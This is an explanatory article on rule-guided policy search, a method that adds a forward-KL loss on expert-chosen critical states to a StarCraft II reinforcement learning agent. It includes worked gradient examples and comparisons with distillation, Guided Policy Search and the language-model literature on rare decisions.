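# Teaching expert rules to a reinforcement learning policy through a divergence loss on hand-picked critical states

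## Policies, teachers and rare decisions: the background

Rule-guided policy search (RGPS) is a method for teaching an expert's rules to a program that otherwise learns by reinforcement learning, that is, by acting, collecting rewards and adjusting its behaviour to collect more. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as one component of an agent of the same name, built at Tencent to play the video game StarCraft II. A human expert writes down a few situations in which one decision matters a great deal, and states the right decision for each. Whenever the agent meets one of these critical states during training, RGPS adds a penalty that grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from the expert's choice. In every other state the penalty is zero and the agent learns as usual.

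The method is not specific to games, but its one large test was in StarCraft II and the standard examples come from that game, so readers need to know a little about it.

### StarCraft II in brief

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment. In the usual match, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, put up buildings, train an army and try to destroy all of the other's buildings. Each player picks one of three races with different units. TStarBot-X trained only on matches in which both players were Zerg, the insect-like race.

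Players see enemy units only within view of their own units, so they have to guess from a few glimpses what army the opponent is preparing and start on the right response before that army arrives.

The possible responses depend on technology. A Zerg base begins as a Hatchery, which gives access to basic ground units such as Zerglings and Roaches. The player can train Hydralisks, Mutalisks, Lurkers and Overseers only after the Hatchery morphs into a Lair. Hydralisks also need a Hydralisk den, which itself requires the Lair. The Lair can later morph into a Hive, which unlocks a further tier.

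Two match-ups recur in the work on RGPS. Mutalisks fly, and Zerglings cannot attack flying units. Hydralisks can, and the player-maintained StarCraft Wiki lists them as a counter to Mutalisks. A player who spots Mutalisks while still on a Hatchery therefore has to morph it into a Lair, build a Hydralisk Den and train Hydralisks, in that order.

The other match-up involves the Lurker, a ground unit that can attack only when burrowed. Most units cannot see burrowed enemies, so a player needs a detector to reveal them. For Zerg, the usual detector is the Overseer, which evolves from the Overlord, a flying support unit. An army without one can walk into a line of Lurkers and die, unable to target them.

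### Learning from reward

The *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a Hatchery, a dozen Zerglings, and two enemy Mutalisks that have just come into view. Strictly speaking, the state also includes everything the player cannot see, and the visible part is called the *observation*. Han and colleagues define the two separately but, as is common, write their training losses in terms of states.

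An *action* is one thing the agent can do in a state, such as ordering the Hatchery to morph into a Lair. A *policy* is a function that gives each action a probability in each state. Here the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and the probability it gives action $a$ in state $s$ is written $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. Suppose only two actions are worth considering in the Mutalisk situation, and the policy gives 0.2 to morphing the Lair and 0.8 to training more Zerglings. The agent then picks its action at random with those probabilities.

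A *reward* is a number that the environment returns after an action. In StarCraft II, the main reward comes only at the end of the match and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An *episode* is one complete run, in this case one match. A match lasts about ten minutes and contains thousands of actions.

To learn from the result, the training program needs some way of judging a single action. The usual one is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state:

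$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ and then following the policy, and $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from following the policy throughout. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the difference, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, as the benefit of picking that one action before returning to the policy. Suppose morphing the Lair has an expected result of 0.6 (four wins for every loss) and training more Zerglings has an expected result of 0.1. The policy's average is then $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, so the Lair has an advantage of 0.4 and the Zerglings −0.1.

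The *policy gradient* turns advantages into changes of the network. Writing $J(\theta)$ for the expected total reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\, A(s,a)\big].$$

The first factor is the direction in which to move the parameters so that action $a$ becomes more likely. The advantage scales this step and reverses it when negative. The network typically computes a raw score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. In that case, the average gradient for an action's score is the action's probability times its advantage. In the example, this is $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$ for the Lair and $0.8 \times (-0.1) = -0.08$ for the Zerglings, so the update shifts probability from the Zerglings to the Lair.

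The formula uses the advantage instead of $Q$ because of how subtracting $V$ affects the updates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the subtraction does not change the average update, only how much individual updates scatter around it. This scatter matters a good deal when rewards are as noisy as the result of a ten-minute match.

### Trial and error

The numbers in the example are invented. A real training program has to estimate $Q$ from matches that the agent has played, and it gets estimates only for actions that the agent took. Trying actions whose value is still unknown is called *exploration*. The simplest form of exploration relies on the policy's randomness. At a probability of 0.2, the agent morphs the Lair in about one in five such situations and the training program soon has results to compare, but at a probability of one in a million it has almost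 none.

A useful strategy may also look bad at first. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a policy that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it now builds a few flying units and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so the policy gradient pushes it back to the ground. The reward would favour flying units only after a long and precise sequence of actions that random variation is very unlikely to produce. Their agent, AlphaStar, has to choose at each step among about $10^{26}$ possible actions, once one counts every combination of order, unit and target. (AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league of human players, in 2019. It was the model for much of TStarBot-X.)

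In *AlphaStar* (2019), a plain-language account of the same project, DeepMind's team wrote that there was almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge. So they trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human matches before it learned from winning and losing. TStarBot-X did the same with 309,571 recorded matches.

A policy that is first trained by imitation can later drift away from the behavior it copied. To prevent this, the training program must measure how far the policy has drifted.

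### KL divergence and distillation

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same actions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

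Take a teacher that gives 0.9 to morphing the Lair and 0.1 to training Zerglings, and compare it with the policy from before, which gives 0.2 and 0.8. With the teacher first, an order that goes by the name of *forward KL*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{policy}) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.354 - 0.208 = 1.146.$$

With the policy first, the *reverse KL*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{teacher}) = 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx -0.301 + 1.664 = 1.363.$$

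The forward direction weights each disagreement by the teacher's probabilities, so it is large when the policy gives little probability to actions that are likely under the teacher. The reverse direction uses the policy's probabilities as weights instead, which makes it large when the policy often picks actions that the teacher's distribution almost rules out.

In this example the forward and reverse KL are close, but they differ greatly when the teacher puts all of its probability on one action, which makes it a *one-hot* target. If that action is the Lair, the forward KL is $\ln(1/0.2) \approx 1.609$, and it falls smoothly as the policy gives the Lair more probability, reaching about 0.105 at a probability of 0.9. The reverse KL divides by the teacher's probability for the Zerglings, which is zero, so it is infinite as long as the policy gives the Zerglings any probability. A rule of the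 form "if this, then do that" is naturally a one-hot teacher, and RGPS uses the forward KL.

*Distillation* trains one policy, the student, to match the action probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained networks to play Atari games, then distilled them into much smaller networks that played as well as their teachers. They also distilled the teachers for several games into a single student, which outperformed both the separate teachers and a network trained on all the games together from the start.

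Policy distillation covers a range of procedures. In a common version, described in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the teacher finishes training and then plays on to produce a fixed dataset, and the student learns from that data without ever acting itself. In *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024), the student also learns from reward, and the divergence from the teacher is an extra term in its loss. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues compared the variants in *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) and found that small changes in the formula can drastically alter both the student's performance and the objective it optimises.

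AlphaStar and TStarBot-X combine distillation with reward. In each, the teacher is a network trained to imitate human players, and a KL term penalises the agent throughout training for moving away from it. Such a network gives action probabilities for every state, including states where it plays badly. Han and colleagues admit that TStarBot-X's teacher was weak, losing about half of its games against human players in Platinum, a middling league.

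An expert's rule is a different sort of teacher. A rule such as "Morph a Lair once the opponent has done so" doesn't apply in the thousands of other moments of a match, but where it does, it can be better than anything the imitating network would do. It also takes only a few lines of code to write. The *expert teacher policy* is the distribution over actions that a rule prescribes in a critical state.

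### League training

A StarCraft II agent also needs opponents. In self-play, the simplest arrangement, the agent plays against copies of itself. It may forget how to beat earlier strategies and cycle through them, as in rock-paper-scissors, beating its latest self each time without improving overall. *League training*, which AlphaStar introduced, uses a growing population of opponents instead. At intervals the training program freezes a copy of each agent and adds it to the league permanently. The *main agent* is the one intended for final use, and it must do well against every opponent. It plays more often against opponents that tend to beat it. Under one of AlphaStar's weighting rules, with an exponent of 2, an opponent that it beats in 50% of games would be chosen 25 times as often as one that it beats in 90%. The other agents, called *exploiters*, look for weaknesses in either the main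 agent or the league as a whole. From time to time the program resets many of them to the imitating network, which keeps their strategies varied. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who train with a player to expose that player's flaws, and who care less about beating anyone else. AlphaStar's league produced almost 900 players in 44 days.

The main agent has to find an answer to each good exploiter by trial and error. One exploiter may specialise in Mutalisks and another in Lurkers, and every answer begins with a decision, such as morphing the Lair, that the main agent might take only once in thousands of steps. Han and colleagues introduced RGPS to shorten this search. They point out that human players learn from the official instructions and a few practice matches that Hydralisks beat Mutalisks, and what they must build first.

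A person can state a useful rule of this kind in one sentence. Where in the training should that sentence go? There are four main answers:

- **The loss, on a few states.** A penalty pulls the policy towards the rule wherever the rule's condition holds, as in RGPS.
- **Demonstrations.** The policy learns to copy recorded play, or a complete teacher, that already follows the rule.
- **The reward.** The agent earns extra reward for doing what the rule recommends.
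- **The choice of action.** A filter removes the actions that the rule forbids, or makes them less likely, before the agent acts.

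## How rule-guided policy search works

RGPS adds one term to the training loss. Han and colleagues define it state by state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RGPS}}(s)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{expert}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big), & s\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{critical}},\\[2pt] 0, & s\notin\mathcal{S}_{\text{critical}}.\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert teacher policy and $\mathcal{S}_{\text{critical}}$ is the set of critical states. This is a forward KL because the teacher is the first argument. The term is zero in all other states, so the teacher's rules only need to cover the critical states, not the whole match.

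### From a condition to a loss

If-else code supplies both the set of critical states and the teacher. The "if" part decides whether a state is critical, and the "then" part gives the target distribution. In pseudocode, the rule "morph a Lair once the opponent has done so" could look like this:

```
def rule_term(obs, policy):
    if (enemy_lair_seen(obs)
            and not own_lair_started(obs)
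            and available(obs, MORPH_LAIR)):
        target = one_hot(MORPH_LAIR)
        return KL(target, policy.ability_probs(obs))
    return 0
```

The second condition switches the rule off once the agent has carried it out. The third switches it off when the game does not allow the order, for instance because the player is short of resources. TStarBot-X masks such orders, which gives them a probability of zero, and a forward KL is infinite when the policy gives zero probability to an action that has positive probability in the target. Without the third condition, training would break the first time the rule called for a Lair that the player lacked the resources to build.

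The training program applies this code to the agent's own matches. Suppose the agent spots an enemy Lair. It still samples its next action from its own policy. The rule only takes effect afterwards, when the program computes the loss for the recorded step and the update makes morphing a Lair a little more likely. In later matches the agent morphs a Lair more often in such situations, and the results feed the ordinary reinforcement learning losses. In this sense RGPS promotes exploration, as Han and colleagues put it.

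They also expect the policy to generalise from the critical states to similar ones. This is plausible, since the same network parameters serve every state. But if the network represents a harmless situation much like a critical one, the rule term raises the probability of morphing a Lair there too. The rule term is zero outside the critical states, so it never teaches the agent when *not* to morph a Lair, and only the other losses can lower that probability.

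A rule's condition should depend only on things the agent can observe. The training program has access to more than that. For example, TStarBot-X's value network, which estimates expected results during training, receives the opponent's unit counts. If a rule for morphing a Lair used those counts, it would mark states as critical that the policy cannot distinguish from ordinary ones, and the agent would learn to morph a Lair in all of them.

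Han and colleagues add the rule term to four losses that they took over from AlphaStar. With a rule weight $\lambda$, the sum is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{V-trace}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPGO}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RGPS}}.$$

- **V-trace** is a policy gradient loss for data that slightly older copies of the agent have produced. It reweights each step by how likely the current policy is to take the same action, up to a cap.
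- **UPGO** (upgoing policy update) reinforces stretches of play that turned out better than the value network expected.
- **The entropy term** penalises a policy that concentrates on too few actions, so that the agent keeps trying others.
- **The distillation term** is the KL penalty that keeps the agent near the imitating network.

TStarBot-X reuses old data, with each recorded step entering about five updates on average. A policy gradient has to correct for the fact that an older policy chose the action. The rule term needs no such correction because it uses only the state and the current policy's probabilities, not the chosen action.

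The rule also takes almost no computation to use as a teacher, because it is an if-statement. The distillation term, by contrast, needs the output of a second neural network at every step. *TLeague* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which describes the software used to train TStarBot-X, suggests computing such a network's outputs on a separate GPU server.

Only the main agent trains with the rule term, since an exploiter can get by with a single strategy that wins.

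### What the term does to the network

The network produces a score, or *logit*, $z_a$ for each action $a$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}},\qquad \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=z_a-\log\sum_b e^{z_b}.$$

To get the gradient, split the KL divergence into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{expert}}\|\pi_\theta)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{expert}}(a)\log\pi_{\text{expert}}(a)-\sum_a\pi_{\text{expert}}(a)\log\pi_\theta(a).$$

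The first part does not depend on the network. For the second, note that raising the score $z_k$ changes $\log\pi_\theta(a)$ at a rate of $1-\pi_\theta(k)$ if $a=k$, and $-\pi_\theta(k)$ otherwise. Averaging over the expert's probabilities, which sum to one, gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RGPS}}}{\partial z_k}=\pi_\theta(k\mid s)-\pi_{\text{expert}}(k\mid s).$$

Training moves each action's score against the gradient of the loss, so the score rises when the policy gives the action a lower probability than the expert does and falls when it gives a higher one. The size of the change is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities.

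With a one-hot target on action $a^*$, only one term of the sum survives and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RGPS}}(s)=-\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s).$$

This is the ordinary loss for training a classifier on labelled examples. RGPS treats each critical state as an example and the expert's choice as its label. If the policy gives probability 0.2 to morphing the Lair, which the expert chose, and 0.8 to training Zerglings, the update raises the Lair's score and lowers the Zerglings' score, each by 0.8 times the rule weight times the learning rate.

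The policy gradient behaves quite differently after a failure. Take a state with three options, in which the agent trains Zerglings, loses, and receives an advantage of −1 for the choice. These are the changes to the scores, again before the learning rate and the rule weight:

| | Zerglings | Roaches | Lair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Change from the policy gradient | −0.30 | +0.29 | +0.01 |
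| Change from a one-hot rule for the Lair | −0.70 | −0.29 | +0.99 |

The policy gradient makes Zerglings less likely, but nearly all the probability they lose goes to Roaches, which cannot attack Mutalisks either. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models. After a wrong answer, the policy gradient moves probability from the sampled word to the other words according to how likely they already were, whether or not they are correct. The paper's method therefore trains on wrong answers with a distillation loss, which has an explicit target, and keeps the policy gradient for correct ones. It scored an average of 9.5 percentage points above a standard policy gradient method on five benchmarks, but it also makes several other changes, so the gain cannot be attributed to the target alone.

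### Why the teacher comes first

With a one-hot target, only the forward KL is usable, since the reverse KL is infinite. *Label smoothing* fixes this by taking a small share of the target, say 0.1, from the expert's action and spreading it over the others. Han and colleagues allow for smoothed targets, which are also useful with the forward KL. A one-hot target keeps pushing the scores apart indefinitely, because a softmax never reaches a probability of one. If 117 orders are available (the number TStarBot-X distinguishes) and the expert's order gets 0.9, the network matches the smoothed target when that order's score is about 7 higher than each of the others. The smoothing has to leave out masked orders, because the policy gives them zero probability and the forward KL would become infinite.

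So a reverse KL to a smoothed target is possible. The trouble is its gradient, which for the score of action $k$ is

$$\pi_\theta(k)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(k)}{\pi_{\text{expert}}(k)}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{expert}})\right].$$

The factor $\pi_\theta(k)$ in front makes the gradient small for any action that the policy rarely takes. With two actions and a target of 0.9 for the Lair and 0.1 for Zerglings, the upward push on the Lair's score is:

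| Policy's probability for the Lair | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.067 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.0011 |

At a probability of 0.2, the two orders of the KL divergence work about equally well. At one in ten thousand, the forward KL pushes about 800 times harder. The bottom row is the relevant one, because an expert writes a rule when the agent rarely takes the right action by itself.

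These figures assume that the program computes the reverse KL over all actions. Often it only estimates the reverse KL from the actions the student sampled, so an action the student never samples contributes nothing. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for language models that learn mathematical reasoning. Here the reverse KL acts as a reward for each sampled word, and the reward is strongly negative when the teacher gives the word a low probability. This discourages the word but doesn't indicate a better one, so the student has to find one by trial and error.

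In a test that trained a small model with reverse KL, training was stable when the teacher came from the same model family. With a stronger teacher whose style of reasoning differed a lot from the student's, the gradients spiked, the scores collapsed, and the answers grew longer and longer. A more exact version, which used the 100 most likely words at each step instead of a single sample, failed in the same way.

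Liu and colleagues' own method takes the teacher's best next word at each point of the student's answer and adds $-\log\pi_\theta$ of that word to the reinforcement learning loss. This is the RGPS loss, a forward KL, with a one-hot target applied at every step. With a student of 7 billion parameters, the method reached an average score of 45.6 on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.4 for a method trained on reward alone. KDRL, which combines reward with reverse KL, reached only 41.7, so adding the teacher through reverse KL lowered the score. Liu and colleagues also found that targets containing more of the teacher's distribution gave no consistent gain over its top choice alone. This is encouraging for RGPS, because its rules typically give only a top choice.

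The experiment differs from StarCraft II in that its teacher is a large network that can respond to any situation and corrects every word instead of one decision in a thousand. But the gradient argument does not depend on these differences, and it is the stronger reason to put the teacher first.

Other divergences fall between the forward and reverse KL, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Luo and colleagues use. It compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds $\ln 2$, even for a one-hot target. But it shares the reverse KL's weakness in a milder form. If the target is one-hot on an action to which the policy gives probability 0.01, the gradient on that action's score has a magnitude of about 0.02, compared with 0.99 for the forward KL.

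### When several actions are acceptable

Some rules allow a choice. Against Mutalisks, a Zerg player can train Hydralisks or build Spore Crawlers, stationary defences that shoot at flying units. Han and colleagues provide for such cases with a *multi-hot* target, which divides the probability among the acceptable actions. With an equal split between two of them, the forward KL has an awkward side effect. Suppose the policy already chooses only between these two, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

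$$\mathrm{KL}=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx-0.294+0.805=0.511.$$

The loss is about 0.51 even though the agent always follows the rule. Its gradient lowers the score of the first action by 0.4 and raises that of the second by 0.4. The expert's advice was to take either action, so it gives no reason for this change. If Hydralisks are the better answer in this match-up, the rule term works against the reward.

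An alternative is to penalise the policy only for the probability that it gives to unacceptable actions. Writing $\mathcal{A}^*$ for the acceptable set and $P=\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}^*}\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for its total probability, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{set}}(s)=-\log P.$$

In the example $P=1$, so both the loss and its gradient are zero. With a single acceptable action, the set loss equals the one-hot loss. The general relation between the two is

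$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{expert}}\|\pi_\theta)=-\log P+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{expert}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\mathcal{A}^*)\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\mathcal{A}^*)$ is the policy's distribution among the acceptable actions, rescaled to sum to one. The first part measures how often the policy breaks the rule. The second measures how far its preferences *within* the rule are from the expert's split, and in the example all of the 0.511 comes from there.

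The difference also affects how the agent learns. Let the policy start with 0.18 for Hydralisks, 0.02 for Spore Crawlers and 0.80 for Zerglings. The multi-hot loss is $1.609+0.511=2.120$, and the set loss is 1.609. Both push the Zerglings' score down by 0.80, but they distribute the gain differently:

| | Hydralisks | Spore Crawlers | Zerglings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hot target (0.5, 0.5, 0) | +0.32 | +0.48 | −0.80 |
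| Set loss | +0.72 | +0.08 | −0.80 |

The set loss mostly strengthens whichever acceptable action the policy already prefers, and that preference may be an accident of the recorded human matches. The multi-hot target raises the probability of the neglected action, so the agent can try it and learn whether it is better. An equal split therefore makes sense early in training, before the rewards have shown which action works better. Later, once the rewards have established a preference, the set loss interferes with it less. Luo and colleagues raise a similar concern about distilling on answers that are already correct, which they say pulls the model towards one predetermined solution and makes its solutions less varied.

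An expert who prefers one option can also write an uneven target, such as 0.8 for Hydralisks and 0.2 for Spore Crawlers. But the probabilities then need to be right, and knowing that 0.8 is the right number is much harder than knowing that Hydralisks are usually better.

### The difference from Guided Policy Search

Han and colleagues distinguish rule-guided policy search from an older method with a similar name. In *Guided Policy Search*, Levine and Koltun (2013) wanted to train neural networks to control simulated bodies that swim, hop, walk and run. They faced much the same problem as in StarCraft II, where a policy that improves in small steps from its own experience needs a great many samples and often gets stuck in a poor solution.

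Levine and Koltun compute their guidance with differential dynamic programming. This algorithm starts from a sequence of movements, approximates how small changes would affect the body's motion and the objective, improves the sequence, and repeats. The resulting trajectories supply *guiding samples*, examples of successful movement that the policy would be unlikely to produce by chance. Levine and Koltun use these samples in the policy optimisation rather than simply having the policy copy them. Importance weights correct for the fact that another controller generated the samples.

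Later versions separate the two activities more sharply. In *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016), a control phase finds several simple policies that each work only locally, for example from one starting position. A supervised phase then trains the neural network to imitate them.

RGPS has no trajectory optimisation stage. Its expert is a person who already knows the answer and provides a handful of isolated decisions, whereas trajectory optimisation produces complete trajectories. RGPS can therefore be used where trajectory optimisation can't, such as in StarCraft II. Differential dynamic programming needs a model of how the world responds to small changes in the action, but in StarCraft II the choice between a Zergling and a Lair is discrete, and half of the relevant state is hidden.

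RGPS is limited to guidance that an expert can put into a rule. A person can explain that Hydralisks beat Mutalisks, but hardly anyone could write down the joint torques for running. RGPS rules also stay the same until somebody edits them, whereas Guided Policy Search can produce new guidance when the policy needs it by rerunning the optimiser.

### What the published description leaves open

Anyone who wants to rebuild RGPS has to settle several details alone, and some of them could decide whether it works.

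The first is the rule weight. Han and colleagues print the sum of the losses without any weights. If the policy gives morphing the Lair a probability of 0.2, the rule loss's push on that action's score is 0.8 with a rule weight of 1 and 0.008 with a weight of 0.01. If the action has an advantage of 0.4, as in the earlier policy gradient example, the policy gradient's push on the same score averages $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. The rule's push could therefore be ten times as strong as the reward's or a tenth as strong, depending on the weight.

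The weight also determines how the rule fares against the distillation term, which pulls towards the imitating network in the same state. Suppose that both terms put the teacher first, with weight $c$ on the distillation. Their gradients cancel where

$$\pi_\theta=\frac{c\,\pi_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda\,\pi_{\text{expert}}}{c+\lambda}.$$

Together, the two terms pull the policy towards a weighted average of the two teachers. If the imitating network gives the Lair a probability of 0.05 and the rule gives it 1, equal weights produce 0.525. A rule weight ten times as large produces 0.91, and one a tenth as large produces 0.14.

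The ratios above hold if the program averages the rule term over all recorded steps, as it does the other losses. If it averages over only the critical steps, and one step in a thousand is critical, the rule term is effectively weighted a thousand times more heavily.

Han and colleagues also give no schedule for the weight. They report only that their 57-day main run used RGPS for the first 42 days and that they switched on a further technique for the last 15, so it is unclear whether the rule term stayed on to the end. Liu and colleagues do give a schedule, in which the weight falls linearly to zero.

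A state can remain critical for many steps, each of which adds to the loss. According to Sun and colleagues, TStarBot-X takes about 1.7 steps per second of game time. If the Lair rule applies from the first sight of the enemy's Lair until the agent starts its own, and the agent has a 0.02 probability of starting one at each step, the rule applies for 50 steps on average, or about half a minute. As the agent learns and that probability rises, the period gets shorter, averaging two steps at a probability of 0.5.

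Other rules have no such natural end. "Train Hydralisks while the enemy has Mutalisks" can apply for minutes, and a one-hot target would lower the probability of every other order throughout, including orders to move the army and attack. A sensible implementation would need a limit, such as a number of Hydralisks after which the state no longer counts as critical.

Finally, an action in TStarBot-X has six parts, and the network chooses them one after another, each depending on the ones before: the ability (what to do), the delay before the next action, whether to queue the order, which units carry it out, which unit it targets, and which position. A rule such as "morph a Lair" mentions only the ability. The probability of a complete action is a product,

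$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\pi_\theta(\text{ability}\mid s)\;\pi_\theta(\text{other parts}\mid s,\text{ability}),$$

so its negative logarithm is a sum, and the program can simply apply the rule term to the ability and leave the rest out. This amounts to a set loss in which every complete action that morphs a Lair is acceptable, no matter which Hatchery it uses or how long the agent waits afterwards.

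This is probably enough for the Lair, since masks rule out most wrong choices of unit. It is less reliable for a Hydralisk Den, which needs a position on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, because an agent that has hardly ever built one has had little practice in placing it. An expert could extend the rule to the position, but a one-hot target would then teach the agent a single cell out of 16,384, when dozens may do equally well. A set loss over all suitable cells would avoid that, but it would need some code to work out which cells are suitable.

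Sun and colleagues give neither a rule weight nor a schedule, and they cite Han and colleagues for the details of the StarCraft II training. Tencent has released the code, which is the natural place to look for the missing values. According to Sun and colleagues, the loss functions are in the TPolicies package, and the module `mnet_v6d6_loss` assembles them for the StarCraft II network.

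## Why rare but decisive choices are hard to learn by trial

Han and colleagues point out that the decision to morph a Lair against Mutalisks comes up perhaps once in the thousands of steps of a match. A policy gradient can in principle teach an agent this choice without any rule, but adding a rule may help because learning without one may take far too long.

Decisive choices are also rare in other tasks. *Apprentice* (Zhou, Zeng et al., 2026) trained an agent for nine browser games on play recorded from hand-written expert programs. The expert only waited on 93.2% of the recorded steps, yet a single mistimed action at a critical moment can end a game. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2025) measured how much single decisions affect the reward of a language model that answers questions by searching the web. It resampled the model's action in each of 294 states from 70 tasks, then let the model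 finish the task. The choice had almost no effect on the reward in over half of the states, but in about 10% of them the reward's standard deviation was above 0.4.

### How hard each loss pushes

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a critical state offers two actions. The policy gives the right one a probability of $p$, and taking it raises the expected result by $\Delta$. Its advantage over the policy's average is then $(1-p)\Delta$. The expected policy gradient on its score is its probability times its advantage, a formula that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) use in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. With a one-hot target and a rule weight of 1, the two upward pushes are

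$$\underbrace{p(1-p)\Delta}_{\text{reward}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{rule term}}.$$

Let $p=0.001$ and $\Delta=0.2$. For an agent that otherwise wins half its matches, a gain of 0.2 means winning 60%, so this decision is important. The reward pushes with a strength of 0.0002 and the rule term with a strength of 0.999, which is $1/(p\Delta)$, or 5,000, times as strong.

This ratio overstates the saving in training time, because the reward's push gets stronger as $p$ rises. If the scores follow their gradients in very small steps, $p$ grows at a rate of $2\Delta p^2(1-p)^2$ under the reward alone and $2p(1-p)^2$ under the rule term alone. Integrating gives the time each needs to bring $p$ up to one half. In the table, one unit of time is 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01, and $\Delta$ is still 0.2:

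| Starting probability | Ratio of the pushes | Time with reward alone | Time with rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 33 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 270 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 2,530 | 4.0 |
| 0.0001 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 5.1 |

When the policy starts with a 0.001 probability of choosing the right action, it learns that action about 640 times faster from the expert rule than from reward. If the starting probability is ten times lower, learning from reward takes about ten times as long, while learning from the rule takes only about one more unit of time.

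*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a result of the same form for simple linear models. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the model's own choices, reinforcement learning takes time of at least order $1/\sigma^2$ to learn the correct answer, while training on labels takes at most order $\ln(1/\sigma)$. In the example above, $\sigma=\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 0.006. Shen and colleagues' measure also resamples the policy's own actions, so with $\sigma$ this small it would class the state as hardly mattering.

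Reinforcement learning can be slow even when its updates account for actions the policy has not tried. Razin and colleagues tested this with classification tasks small enough to compute the exact gradient over every possible answer. They first trained models to spread their probability over several labels for each example, then declared a single label correct. For some examples, the correct label was one that this training had made unlikely. Reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward.

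A third action can make matters worse. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The policy soon leaves the worst action but moves to the second-best, where it stays for over 7,000 updates. The worst action still has some probability, which pulls the average reward down, so the second-best action is above average and its score keeps rising. While the policy strongly favors the second-best action, the best action gains on it only if the best is at least four times as likely as the worst. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs far slower cases, also with exact gradients, but these are worst cases, not typical tasks.

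There are other possible remedies besides an expert's rule. Mei and Osband give less weight to rare actions with negative advantages, and with their method the policy moves away from the second-best action much sooner. But an agent that learns from samples still has to try the right action before this can help. Another remedy is to strengthen the entropy term, which TStarBot-X already has. Mei and colleagues proved that such a term greatly speeds up convergence when every state has its own scores, but in large action spaces it may only spread the probability over useless actions. Razin and colleagues tried stronger entropy terms, higher learning rates and more random sampling on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about texts, and none of them improved on the default training reward of 0.10. Supervised training before the reinforcement learning raised it to 0.54.

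### One result for thousands of actions

The arithmetic so far has used expected gradients, but a real agent has to estimate them from matches. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a sampled update carries information only about the action the agent took. At $p=0.001$, the agent therefore learns nothing directly about the Lair in, on average, 999 of every 1,000 visits to the critical state.

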